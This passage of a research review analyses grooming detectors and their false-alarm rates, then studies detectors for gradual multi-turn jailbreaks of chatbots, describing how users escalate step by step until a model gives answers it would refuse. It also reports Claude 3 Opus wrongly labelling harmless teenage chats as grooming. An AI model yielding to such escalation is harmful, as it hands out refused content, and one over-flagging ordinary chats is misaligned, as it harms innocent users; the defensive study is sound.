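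If the twentieth risky turn of a grooming chat is turn 90, the system gets a reward of about 0.90 for stopping at turn 18 if that turn is risky, and a penalty of the same size if it is safe. By turn 300 the reward and penalty have both shrunk to 0.05, but the penalty for never stopping is still 1. Late in a grooming chat, the system therefore does better to stop on a safe turn than not to stop at all. In a harmless chat, an early stop is the worst mistake, because the system takes a large penalty and loses the reward for waiting. An and colleagues raised that reward to +1 after finding that a smaller one led the system to stop too soon.

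Scaling the reward by speed increased the system's latency-weighted F1 from 0.214 to 0.365. With a constant reward of +1 for a correct alarm and −1 for a failure, the system raised alarms sooner but much less accurately.

The full system took about 23 milliseconds per turn on one consumer graphics card, so speed and hardware are unlikely to prevent anyone from using it on live chats.

### Two metrics with different winners

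The figure of 0.365 comes from a turn-level metric introduced by An and colleagues, in which an alarm in a grooming chat counts as correct only if it falls on a risky turn. The two-tier method with BERT-base scored 0.062 on this metric. On the older chat-level metric, where any alarm in a grooming chat is correct, the two-tier method scored 0.244 and SCoRL 0.401. The simpler model from the first phase of training, without reinforcement learning, scored higher than both, at 0.489.

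Converting the published precision and recall back into numbers of chats makes the reason clearer. The test set had 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones.

| | Two-tier method (BERT-base) | Supervised, with turn labels | SCoRL, with turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats flagged at a risky turn | 15 | 22 | 59 |
| Grooming chats flagged at a safe turn | 54 | 47 | 9 |
| Grooming chats missed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
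| Harmless chats flagged | 252 | 40 | 56 |
| Latency-weighted F1, turn-level | 0.062 | 0.211 | 0.365 |
| Latency-weighted F1, chat-level | 0.244 | 0.489 | 0.401 |

Reinforcement learning moved the alarms in grooming chats from safe turns to risky ones. It didn't reduce the number of harmless chats that the system flagged, which rose from 40 to 56. An and colleagues write that the system learns to wait until it can confidently tell grooming from normal conversation, but these counts don't support that. It learned to wait for a risky turn. (The increase of 16 may itself be noise, since An and colleagues report a single figure for each system, and Vogt and colleagues found large differences between training runs of the same model.)

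Which metric is better depends on what happens after an alarm. If a moderator reads the recent messages, an alarm on a risky turn is more useful, because the moderator may dismiss a warning when the conversation so far looks friendly. If the platform responds by checking the adult's age or contacts, a warning during trust-building could be the most valuable kind. The chat-level metric counts that early warning as a success and the turn-level metric counts it as a mistake, whether or not the detector had a good reason for it.

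Turn-level recall can also overstate how many grooming chats get an alarm on a risky turn. An alarm on a safe turn counts as a false positive, not a miss, so it lowers precision but not recall. The two-tier method therefore has a recall of 1.0, even though it raised an alarm on a risky turn in only 15 of the 69 grooming chats. SCoRL has a reported recall of 98.3%, but it raised an alarm on a risky turn in 59 of the 69 chats, or 85.5%.

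The two-tier method scored 0.81 in Vogt and colleagues' tests but only 0.062 in An and colleagues' tests. An and colleagues retrained the method, and their version raised the alarm later, with a speed of 0.69 instead of 0.91. In their smaller test, with ten harmless chats for every grooming chat, the chat-level score works out at about 0.64. Including all 11,733 harmless chats lowers it to 0.244, and the rest of the drop comes from requiring the alarm to fall on a risky turn. The two-tier method was not trained on turn labels, so comparing 0.365 with 0.062 partly compares a system trained for the metric with one that wasn't. The chat-level gap, 0.401 against 0.244, is a fairer measure of the improvement.

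### What stage information adds

An and colleagues credit much of their improvement to turn labels based on luring theory, a theory of grooming. That explanation combines two possible causes. The labels are finer, because they mark which turns in a grooming chat are risky, and the theory might have directed the annotators to turns that other people would have overlooked.

The evidence for finer labels is good, though the experiment exaggerates their benefit. An and colleagues trained the same supervised model without turn labels by treating every turn of a grooming chat as risky. Its chat-level score fell from 0.489 to 0.018 because it flagged more than half of the harmless chats. But this control was almost bound to fail. The grooming chats in the training data were much longer than the harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of all training turns were labelled risky, including greetings and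 small talk. The control also had no second tier, so one positive result was enough to raise an alarm. The two-tier method, which used whole-chat labels more carefully, scored 0.244.

There is no comparable evidence that the theory helped. The labels given to the model reduced luring theory to a distinction between safe and risky turns. Someone who didn't know the theory might have produced similar labels by marking sexual talk and plans to meet. The theory probably helped annotators identify reframing, which can use innocent words, but An and colleagues didn't measure how much reframing contributed. To isolate the theory's effect, they would have had to train the same model on equally fine-grained labels from annotators who didn't know the theory, and compare the results.

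The other studies don't isolate whether knowing the stage improves the detection of grooming either. Cano and colleagues couldn't measure this because they built their classifiers to predict the stages themselves. Escalante and colleagues tested position in a chat, which is only loosely related to stage. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a remark by Peersman and colleagues that, in preliminary experiments, plain words and punctuation worked better in their message-level classifier than word lists for approach, desensitisation and relationships from earlier research. This counts slightly against the theory, but they tested only one set of word lists, and word lists are a crude way to represent a process.

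SCoRL also makes little use of the most interesting part of a stage model, the idea that a conversation develops. Its task ends at the first alarm, and a single risky turn is enough to justify one. A system that recognised only the first sexual message would therefore receive most of the available reward. Training doesn't require SCoRL to use the 50 earlier turns it has as context, though it might still learn from them that a question about parents means something different after a run of compliments. Turns labelled as grooming in the narrow sense, which contain the sexual talk and reframing, accounted for 71% of its alarms.

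An and colleagues argue that SCoRL doesn't simply react to sexual terms. They show a sexual conversation between consenting adults that the two-tier method wrongly flagged and SCoRL did not. The example is relevant, but it's only one conversation. The harmless data include many sexual chats from Omegle, and the share of those that each system flagged would be much stronger evidence.

A detector that really used stages might record which processes had appeared so far, such as isolation, secrecy and desensitisation, and raise its estimate when several occurred together. Researchers could then remove only the record and see how much worse the detector became. *Toward Integrated Solutions* calls for more work on interventions that take account of stages. The review's search for studies from October 2024 to the start of December 2025 added only five computational ones.

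The systems with published early-detection scores are also small by current standards. The RoBERTa model that An and colleagues used has about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and had to learn to recognize grooming from 77 examples. Current LLMs can follow a written description of grooming without being trained on example chats. Researchers have begun testing them. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) cites a study by Prosser and Edwards on how LLMs assess human conversations, and the study's title refers to "false risk finding".

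LLMs would make the missing comparison easy to run. A researcher could give the same model the same chats twice, once with definitions of the stages and once with a plain definition of grooming, and compare the alarms. The test would be imperfect, because the model's training data probably included the stage models, and it may apply them even without the definitions.

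## False alarms

Grooming is rare, so a detector that flags only a small share of harmless conversations can still raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Published tests understate this problem because their share of grooming chats is probably higher than that in real traffic.

### From a test set to a million chats

In the chat-level test by An and colleagues, the older two-tier method flagged 252 of the 11,733 harmless chats, a false-positive rate of 2.1%. Their own system, SCoRL, flagged 56, or 0.5%, and caught 68 of the 69 grooming chats.

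Even with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, most of SCoRL's alarms would be wrong if grooming were rare. If a platform ran it on a million chats, 100 of which were grooming, it would catch about 99 of the 100 and raise about 4,800 false alarms among the other 999,900 chats, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

For a detector with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the precision at base rate $b$ is

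$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

| Grooming chats per million | Precision of the two-tier method | Precision of SCoRL |
|---|---|---|
| 5,800 (as in the test set) | 21.5% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The base rate of 100 in a million is an assumption, and the true rate must differ between platforms. An app that introduces teenagers to strangers will have more grooming than one that people use for work.

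The effect is visible in An and colleagues' smaller test, which had ten harmless chats for every grooming chat. SCoRL's turn-level precision in that test was 0.819 instead of 0.475.

If 100 chats in a million are grooming, a detector with SCoRL's recall needs a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 for half of its alarms to be correct. SCoRL's rate is nearly 50 times higher, and the test set is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 11,733 harmless chats, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about one in 3,900. At that rate, about 28% of its alarms would be correct.

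All of these figures could be wrong for a real platform if its harmless chats differ from the Omegle chats that make up most of the test. The false-positive rate could be higher among couples and close friends, and lower on a platform where people rarely talk about sex.

### Longer chats, more chances

The harmless chats in this test averaged only 36 turns, and longer ones would give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose that the risk of a false alarm is the same at every turn and doesn't depend on what happened earlier. If a detector flags a share $f$ of harmless 36-turn chats, it will flag this share of harmless chats with $n$ turns:

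$$1-(1-f)^{n/36}$$

SCoRL raised 56 false alarms in roughly 420,000 harmless turns, or one in every 7,500. At that rate, two friends who exchange 50 messages a day would set one off about every five months. About 24% of harmless chats with 2,050 turns, the average length of the grooming chats, would set off at least one. For the two-tier method, the share is about 71%.

The 24% estimate assumes a constant risk per turn, so it could be too high or too low. If false alarms depend mainly on who is talking, a couple who discuss sex may set one off within the first few dozen turns, while two colleagues never do. Few other chats would then be flagged as they got longer, and the share of flagged chats could stay near 0.5%. But people often become more intimate as they get to know each other, so the risk per turn could also rise, and the true share would be above 24%. Only a test on long harmless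 chats could show how the risk changes.

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without a unit. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of short chat segments may be unusable, while one that wrongly flags 0.5% of users in a year might be acceptable.

### Language models that found grooming in harmless chats

Early LLMs were prone to false alarms. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, tested six of them: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Gemini, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B. They used excerpts from eight real chats that they considered free of grooming. Four chats were between adults and four between people who said they were under 18. In each group, two chats were ordinary and two were sexually explicit.

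For each participant, the researchers asked whether that person was at risk, first in general and then of online grooming. They also asked for advice, once in general and once on how to avoid online grooming. They gave the resulting 64 prompts to each model ten times, producing 3,840 answers. They scored the risk assessments from +2, for finding no grooming and analysing the chat well, to −2, for finding definite grooming and giving harmful reasons.

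The models generally did worse when the question named grooming. LLaMA 2's average score for one participant in an explicit chat between teenagers fell from 2 to −1.8. The models also invented details and relied on unconvincing evidence more often when the question mentioned grooming. ChatGPT 4 performed best, and its average for identifying risk did not fall below zero in any chat it agreed to assess.

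Claude 3 Opus was by far the most likely to report grooming where the researchers saw none. In one explicit chat between teenagers, it labelled the girl's behaviour "textbook" grooming because she was trying to build trust, although most new friends do the same. Across repeated runs on that chat, it did not always identify the same participant as the offender. This kind of error could lead a platform to punish the person it was trying to protect.

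The experiment can't provide a false-positive rate, because the scores combine a model's conclusion with the quality of its reasoning. Eight chats is also a very small sample. Prosser and Edwards had to accept the ages that people gave in the chats, so one of the supposed teenagers could have been an adult. Some of their labels are debatable too. The chat that Claude 3 Opus called textbook grooming was between a 17-year-old and a 14-year-old, and a cautious reader could worry about that age gap without being biased towards finding grooming.

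Much more capable models have since replaced all six, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Current models probably confuse the participants or ignore their stated ages less often. But the effect of naming grooming is worth testing again, because a detector based on a stage model would give an LLM a list of stages to look for. The LLM might then flag more grooming chats simply because it finds the stages in chats of every kind. A test of whether the stages help therefore needs harmless chats as well as grooming chats.

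### Detectors on live platforms

Companies have used grooming detectors on real chats for years, but they have published little about errors. Microsoft (2020) announced a detector called Project Artemis. Engadget's *Microsoft releases a free tool to fight online child abuse* (2020) reports that several companies, including Roblox and the messaging service Kik, helped to develop it, and that the nonprofit Thorn licensed it to other companies for free. The tool estimated the probability that a conversation was grooming. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's new tech scans online chats to catch child predators* explains that each company decided how high the probability had to be before a moderator read the conversation. Two companies with the same tool could therefore have had very different numbers of false alarms.

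Microsoft has since withdrawn the announcement as out of date. Its current figures, in the *Digital Safety Content Report*, combine grooming with abuse imagery. The report states that Microsoft acted against 22,651 consumer accounts in 2025 for either reason and reinstated 15.08% of them, or about 3,400, after appeals. These figures don't show how often the grooming detector was wrong, because most of the reversals could concern images, and some people whom Microsoft wrongly suspended may never have appealed.

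Roblox, a gaming platform whose users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, has explained its detector, Sentinel, in more detail (Roblox, 2025). Sentinel converts each message into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and compares it with two sets of examples, one from users with a long record of good behaviour and one from conversations that Roblox removed for endangering children. Messages closer to the harmful examples get higher risk scores, and Sentinel ignores messages that resemble neither set.

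Sentinel then looks at how a user's scores are distributed over time. An average would let an offender hide a few risky messages among many harmless ones, while a simple count would penalise people who chat a lot. Roblox instead uses skewness, which measures whether a distribution has a long tail on one side. In a simplified case where a share $p$ of a user's messages score 1 and the rest score 0,

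$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The formula does not include the number of messages, so a talkative user gets the same result as a quiet one with the same mix of messages. This is a sensible way to handle long chats, although a talkative user may still give the system more chances to make a mistake.

Skewness also falls as the share of risky messages rises, from 9.8 when 1% are risky to 2.7 when 10% are and zero when half are. A system that used only skewness would therefore rate the worst offenders as the least suspicious. Roblox presumably still catches them, because Sentinel also flags users whose messages closely match the harmful examples overall.

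Roblox says that in the first half of 2025 Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation and accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected. It has not said how many alarms its analysts examined to find those cases. InfoQ (2025) notes that Sentinel prioritizes recall over precision, so people have to investigate every suspicious case. The 1,200 reports show that the system finds cases trained analysts consider worth reporting, but not its precision, its false-positive rate or how much grooming it misses.

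Roblox has released Sentinel for other companies to use. ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, says a second version lets companies test the system on their own labelled chats and shows reviewers why it flagged a case. If companies published the results of such tests, outsiders could compare error rates.

The social app Yubo has come closer than other companies to publishing a false-alarm rate. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), moderators took no action on 20% of Yubo's automatic alarms in 2023 and 13% in 2024. These figures combine alarms for grooming and new abuse imagery. Because they are shares of alarms rather than of harmless chats, they imply a precision of 80% in 2023 and 87% in 2024, if the moderators were right.

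That is far better than the 2% in the example above. Grooming may be more common on Yubo than one chat in 10,000, or Yubo may accept lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Its tools may also mostly catch open sexual requests, which are easier to recognise than a slow build-up. The moderators may have agreed too readily with the software, or acted because a chat broke some other rule. Without Yubo's recall and base rate, there is no way to tell these explanations apart. Still, the figures are reasonable evidence that a company can run such a system without overwhelming its moderators with false alarms.

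Google's error rate in the same Commission report is much lower, at 0.54% of alarms in 2024, but it comes from matching files against known abuse images. That doesn't require interpreting what anyone means, so the rate doesn't indicate how well software can assess a conversation.

### What happens to the reports

In the United States, companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes many of them to police abroad. The European Commission found that NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. The increase could reflect more grooming, more detection or a greater willingness to report. It doesn't show what share of the reports were correct.

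Police statistics don't show how many reports are false alarms. In 2024, Denmark received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases, or about one for every five reports. Reports that lead to no case aren't necessarily false alarms, because they may be duplicates or lack the information police need to identify anyone. Sweden told the Commission that some reports do not describe a crime under Swedish law, and that several reports about one user can become a single police report. Both countries' figures cover all kinds of child sexual abuse reports, including those about images.

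The same caution applies to complaints in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies. Police said that more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on were not actionable. NCMEC also found problems with the consistency and quality of nearly 1.2 million reports from Meta about online enticement and child sex trafficking. Meta replied that the facts are more nuanced. Many of these problems concern missing information, such as a suspect's location, which can make a report useless even when a child is in danger.

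Roblox's letters to the committee's chairman describe a different kind of error. In April, Roblox (2026) rejected the claim that its reports had significant quality problems, but accepted that extra information without context could overload police. A month later, Roblox (2026) said it had changed its reporting threshold to reduce the "noise" of reports that police couldn't act on. The company and NCMEC had also found reports that named people as victims when they may only have been bystanders in the chat. A detector can make this kind of mistake about people's roles even when it correctly identifies grooming in a conversation.

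By August 2026, NCMEC thought the companies' reporting had improved significantly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Companies had added context, reduced irrelevant reports and made victims easier to identify. None of this measures how often a text classifier mistakes an ordinary conversation for grooming.

### Human review

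Supporters of these systems can reply that an alarm only selects a conversation for a person to read and doesn't accuse anyone. This is a good answer to the low precision in the example, because a moderator would have to read about 10,000 chats at random to find one grooming chat, but only about 49 of the chats SCoRL flags.

A second check also improves precision. Suppose reviewers keep 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, and their mistakes are independent of the detector's. About 89 of the 99 correct alarms would remain, along with about 240 of the 4,800 false ones. Precision would rise from 2% to about 27%, but the reviewers would discard about ten grooming chats that the detector had found.

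The two checks are unlikely to be independent if the reviewer reads only the text that set off the alarm. An affectionate or sexual conversation that the software wrongly flags could also mislead a person, especially one told to look for grooming. If reviewers kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, precision after review would be about 8.5%.

Information from outside the chat would make the second check more independent. For example, a reviewer could look at whether an adult account has contacted many children or whether other users have reported it. Knowing both people's ages would help a great deal, but platforms often have to estimate them. This additional evidence can also be wrong. NCMEC's complaints about Meta included false positives from a tool that looks for users who may be lying about their age.

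In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse imagery from its AI training data. After human review, it concluded that 99.6% were false positives. It has since withdrawn those reports, and now has people check material from the public web before it submits a report. The case involved images, not chat, but it shows how much work an automatic system can create for others when nobody checks its output first.

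Suppose a platform with Roblox's 6.1 billion chat messages a day divided them into chats of 36 messages and ran SCoRL on all of them. At the base rate in the example, it would get about 825,000 alarms a day. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the platform would need about 17,000 people working eight hours a day. A company would instead raise the alarm threshold until its reviewers could keep up, and would therefore miss more grooming. The number of reviewers may thus limit recall as much as the quality of the software does.

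Review also intrudes on privacy, even when the reviewer decides correctly. In the example, strangers would read about 4,800 harmless conversations for every million on the platform. Detectors react to affection and sex, so reviewers would probably most often see the conversations that people most want to keep private. Some groups could also lose more privacy than others. Prosser and Edwards found that several of their models had difficulty treating consensual conversations between adults about bondage and sadomasochism as acceptable, and a reviewer could have the same bias.

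The European Union has not settled how to weigh the harm from false alarms against the protection of children. A temporary exemption from its privacy rules gave messaging companies a legal basis for voluntarily detecting child sexual abuse online, but it expired on 3 April 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that member states completed the adoption of a new exemption on 23 July. The new rules apply until 3 April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Negotiations on a permanent law continue.

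Patrick Breyer, a privacy campaigner, argues that scanning on this scale is unjustified because the Commission can't say how many convictions result from it. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the benefit is small. Convictions are an incomplete measure, since a warning could protect a child without leading to a prosecution. Most of the debate is also about scanning images, which has different error rates and alternatives from scanning conversations.

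False alarms do the most harm when a reviewer wrongly believes that someone is an offender. An and colleagues warn that a detector's mistakes could lead to an innocent person being accused. Appeals give only a rough idea of how often this happens. Yubo received 1,159 complaints about suspended accounts in the EU in 2023 and restored about 50 accounts. In 2024 it received 31 complaints and restored none. The fall is so steep that the company may have changed what it counts. Appeals can also miss mistakes, because an innocent user who found the accusation humiliating might quietly leave the platform rather than complain.

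The precision a platform needs depends on what it does next. A 2% chance of grooming may be enough to justify having a trained reviewer read part of a conversation, if one thinks finding a groomer is worth invading the privacy of about 48 innocent pairs of people. It is far too low to justify a suspension. Even after the second check in the example, a platform that suspended everyone still under suspicion would punish nearly three innocent people for each offender. At that stage it would be better to pause an adult's contact with children while someone checks ages and earlier reports, and to reserve suspension or a police report for cases with stronger evidence.

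## Users who escalate gradually in conversations with AI

Detectors built for grooming can help with AI systems only if conversations with those systems have a similar structure. How similar they are depends on who is at risk. A user can lead a model by small steps to an answer it would refuse if asked outright, but several components of grooming have no counterpart in that case. The stage models of grooming apply much more directly when a user employs an AI model against another person, because the victim is human, though the company that runs the model may see only part of what happens.

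### Which components carry over to a model

An LLM generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own previous replies, so earlier turns affect its later answers. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which attacks spread over several turns succeeded significantly more often than single requests.

Gradual escalation by a user resembles trust-building and desensitisation in grooming, since the model ends up accepting a request it would have refused at the start. A child's trust in an adult lasts from one day to the next, but the effect on a model is usually confined to one conversation because each new chat starts afresh unless the product stores memories.

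| Component of grooming | Closest counterpart when a user works on a model |
|---|---|
| Trust development | Earlier turns that make the model more willing to comply |
| Desensitisation and reframing | Gradual movement towards a request that the model would refuse |
| Compliance testing | Finding out what the model refuses |
| Isolation | None: the model has no family or friends, and its provider can usually read the chat |
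| Secrecy | None that lasts: the model has nobody to tell and does not need to stay silent afterwards |
| Approach | None: the user receives the harmful answer in the chat itself |
| Injury to the target | None to the model: the harm usually falls on other people |

A user who tells a model to disregard its developer's instructions is making an open request in a single message, so a message-level filter can look for it. Calling this isolation would stretch the analogy with grooming.

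Isolation and secrecy were among the best signs of grooming in the red-flag survey by Jeglic and colleagues, but they have no counterpart in an attack on a model, which is a serious loss for a detector. Trust-building does have a counterpart, but it was one of the weakest signs in the survey.

The way a user responds to refusals may be a better feature to carry over from grooming to AI conversations. In the Australian police logs, the men often apologised, reassured the child or applied pressure when the child seemed reluctant. A model's refusals are easier to recognise than a child's reluctance, so a detector could check whether refusals become rarer as the user persists.

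Mishra and colleagues' detector includes a signal based on the slope of the refusal rate over recent turns, which rises when refusals become less frequent. They combined it with two others, the distance from the opening topic and the amount of sensitive information collected so far. They scored the combination by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

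The combination scored 0.598 with or without the refusal signal. This is only weak evidence against the idea. The researchers generated the conversations from templates, and distance from the opening topic perfectly separated the sessions that imitated gradual pressure from their harmless counterparts, so the refusal signal could not improve detection in the cases it was meant for.

Gradual attacks on a model can also be much shorter than grooming chats. An attack may take fewer than ten messages, while the median complete grooming chat in the collection that Vogt and colleagues used had 1,055. A detector trained on grooming would have to recognise the same pattern in a conversation about a hundredth as long.

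### A detector with a memory

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the security company Highflame, describes a detector that carries information forward from each turn to the next. The detector first uses BERT to turn each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning. Training makes the embedding emphasise words relevant to attacks.

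The embedding then enters a recurrent network, which keeps a state of 2,048 numbers and updates it at every turn. If $h_{t-1}$ is the old state and $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new one based on the latest message and the old state, the update is

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t\odot(\tilde h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the old state the network replaces. Where an entry is close to 0, the state can keep some information from an early message for many turns.

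A final classifier takes the state and the embedding of the current message, and estimates the probability that the conversation is harmful. Because the embedding is a direct input, the classifier can react to an openly harmful request even when nothing suspicious came before.

A running sum keeps one number, so it can't record what kind of risk occurred. A state of 2,048 numbers could, in principle, represent the kinds of risk and their order. But Albrethsen and colleagues did not train the network to recognise stages, and their labels distinguish only safe conversations from unsafe ones. They use grooming as an analogy when they write that a multi-turn attack "grooms the model".

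The detector's training data contained 437,058 sequences, about a fifth of them malicious. The test set contained 210 multi-turn attacks from six collections and 800 harmless conversations from four. The detector had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86, so it caught about 174 attacks and raised about 28 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 3.5%.

If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of the system's alarms would be correct, by the same calculation as for grooming detectors. The table shows the results of this calculation for several of the other systems that Albrethsen and colleagues tested.

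| Detector | Recall | Precision in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
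| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.8% | 0.6% |

DeepContext caught more than twice as many attacks as Qwen3Guard, but also raised about twice as many false alarms. When attacks are rare, alarms from the two detectors are therefore almost equally unreliable, and DeepContext's advantage is that it misses fewer attacks.

The test doesn't show that the memory caused this advantage, because Albrethsen and colleagues compared their detector with other companies' systems but not with a version of their own without memory between turns. Their detector also had the highest F1 on single requests, where memory can't help, at 0.98 compared with 0.88 for the runner-up. Better training data or better embeddings could therefore explain much of its lead on longer conversations.

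The detector's training data also included other examples from three of the collections used in the test. The researchers kept the test conversations out of training, but a detector can still learn the style of a collection.

DeepContext also embeds only the user's messages, so it has no direct access to the model's refusals. If a user tries again after a refusal, DeepContext has to infer the refusal from what the user writes next. A grooming detector that reads only the adult's side of a chat has the same limitation.

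DeepContext first flagged an attack after 4.24 turns on average. Such an average can mislead, as Albrethsen and colleagues point out for Qwen3Guard, which averaged 3.12 turns but had low recall and probably caught mostly obvious attacks. The average also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the first harmful answer, which would require the detection lead that Yan and colleagues proposed.

### Length as a shortcut

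The attacks in the DeepContext test had a median of seven turns and a maximum of 49, while the harmless conversations had a median of four and a maximum of 18. The detector therefore had more chances to flag an attack than a harmless conversation, though the difference in length is much smaller than in the grooming data that An and colleagues used.

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how much conversation length can distort a result. They ran 7,525 automated attacks against four models, each limited to eight exchanges (a user message and the model's reply). About 70% succeeded. They embedded every message and treated each conversation as a path through embedding space. They used features of the path, such as its total length and how directly it moved away from its starting point, to predict whether the attack would succeed.

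At first, a classifier predicted almost perfectly which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.991. But failed attacks always used all eight exchanges, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average, so the classifier could do very well by measuring the length of the conversation. When the researchers removed the number of exchanges from the data, the classifier used the length of the path instead and scored the same.

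They then kept only conversations with at least six exchanges and cut each one to the first six, which lowered the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimated that length accounted for about 95% of the original separation, measured as squared discriminability. The features still contained some information early on, since the first two exchanges alone gave an AUROC of 0.61. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on six exchanges and performed at chance on four.

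The shorter test kept nearly every failed attack but only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful ones, because most of the other successful attacks had finished before the sixth exchange. The lower AUROC therefore describes relatively slow attacks, which makes it more relevant to gradual escalation but a poor guide to how well the method would predict all attacks.

Ozmen and Majumdar interpret one of the remaining features, the longest run in which a number in the embeddings does not rise, as the model gradually conceding. This is speculative, because they did not check whether such runs coincide with concessions.

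Unlike DeepContext, PsychoPass distinguishes attacks that succeed from those that fail, because all of its conversations were attacks. A provider that already suspected an attack could use such a prediction, but the study doesn't show how many ordinary users the method would flag.

Mishra and colleagues found an even simpler shortcut in CoSafe, a collection of attacks on chatbots. In the version they used, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program could get a perfect score just by counting messages.

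They therefore built a collection in which every conversation has eight user messages and every attack has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. On this collection, distance from the opening topic had an AUROC of only 0.55. At a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations. People often change the subject, or go deeper into it, for good reasons.

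A small recurrent network trained on the three signals did far better, with an AUROC of 0.993 and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose LLM, made no mistakes when given the complete transcripts. The text therefore contained enough information to separate the attacks from their harmless counterparts, even when length and topic matched. These results probably overstate performance on real conversations, because templates produced both groups.

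### High scores and rising scores

Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, use a simpler memory. An LLM rates the risk of each exchange, and a formula combines this rating with the previous score:

$$R_t = \alpha R_{t-1} + \beta I_t + \gamma P_t$$

Here $I_t$ is the new rating, and $P_t$ adds points for patterns such as a sudden change of language or subject. The system warns the user when $R_t$ reaches 1.65 and blocks the conversation at 2.475.

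In Kulkarni and Namer's example, the first exchange has a rating of 4 and a pattern score of 0.6, which gives a total of 2.12 and leads to a warning. The second has a rating of 5, which raises the total to 3.256, and the system blocks the conversation. Weights of $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ reproduce both totals.

With these weights, only 30% of the old score survives each exchange, so repeated moderate risk has a limited effect. If every exchange has a rating $I$ and no suspicious patterns, the score approaches

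$$\frac{0.5\,I}{1-0.3} \approx 0.71\,I$$

If every exchange in a conversation were rated 3, its score would approach 2.14, so the system would issue warnings but never block it. A conversation rated 2 at every exchange would never get a warning. The formula therefore behaves more like an average than the running sum described earlier, and it can miss slow, steady pressure.

The worked example doesn't test gradual escalation either, because the first exchange was already risky enough for a warning. Kulkarni and Namer report no recall or false-positive rate, but they do report that setting the weights or thresholds 10 to 15% wrong could cause too many false alarms or let attacks through. A provider would therefore have to tune the system for each product, and would need realistic harmless conversations to do it.

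*HoneyRoute* (2026) provides some evidence that a detector should look for rising risk. In its tests, the risk scores of attacks rose from turn to turn, while those of harmless conversations stayed flat but fairly high, just below the level that would trigger an alarm for a single message. Rules based on the trend caught every attack and flagged 0 to 7% of the harmless conversations, while rules based on the accumulated level flagged 73 to 97% of them.

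This supports the bonus that Corll added for consecutive increases, and the broader idea from stage models that direction matters. But one of the main tests had only 14 attacks, and catching all 14 is compatible with a true recall of about 81%. In eight of the 14, the alarm came only at the final turn, when the user made the harmful request. In these tests, a rising score was a good sign of an attack but often didn't give early warning.

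### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Detecting grooming early is essential because much of the harm happens after the chat, where software can't intervene. A company that runs an AI model, however, can check an answer after generating it and withhold it if it is harmful. A detector can therefore still prevent the harm if it recognises the attack late, as long as it does so before the user sees the answer.

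Zhang and colleagues designed a detector for this situation. It gives the latest exchange a risk score and stops the conversation if the score crosses a threshold. They choose the threshold using $n$ known attacks. To stop at least a share $\gamma$ of future attacks in time, the threshold must stop at least this share of the known ones:

$$\frac{n+1}{n}\,\gamma$$

With 60 known attacks and a target of 90%, the detector must stop at least 55 of the 60. A new attack then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time, if it comes from the same population as the known ones. The 90% is an average over possible sets of known attacks. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that blocked every conversation before it started would also meet it.

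Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Between 3 and 13% of the attacks written by LLMs still succeeded. Attacks written by people succeeded 20% of the time against a model with its normal safeguards and 47% of the time against one set up to comply more readily. Most published tests rely heavily on automated attacks, so they may underestimate how often human attackers succeed.

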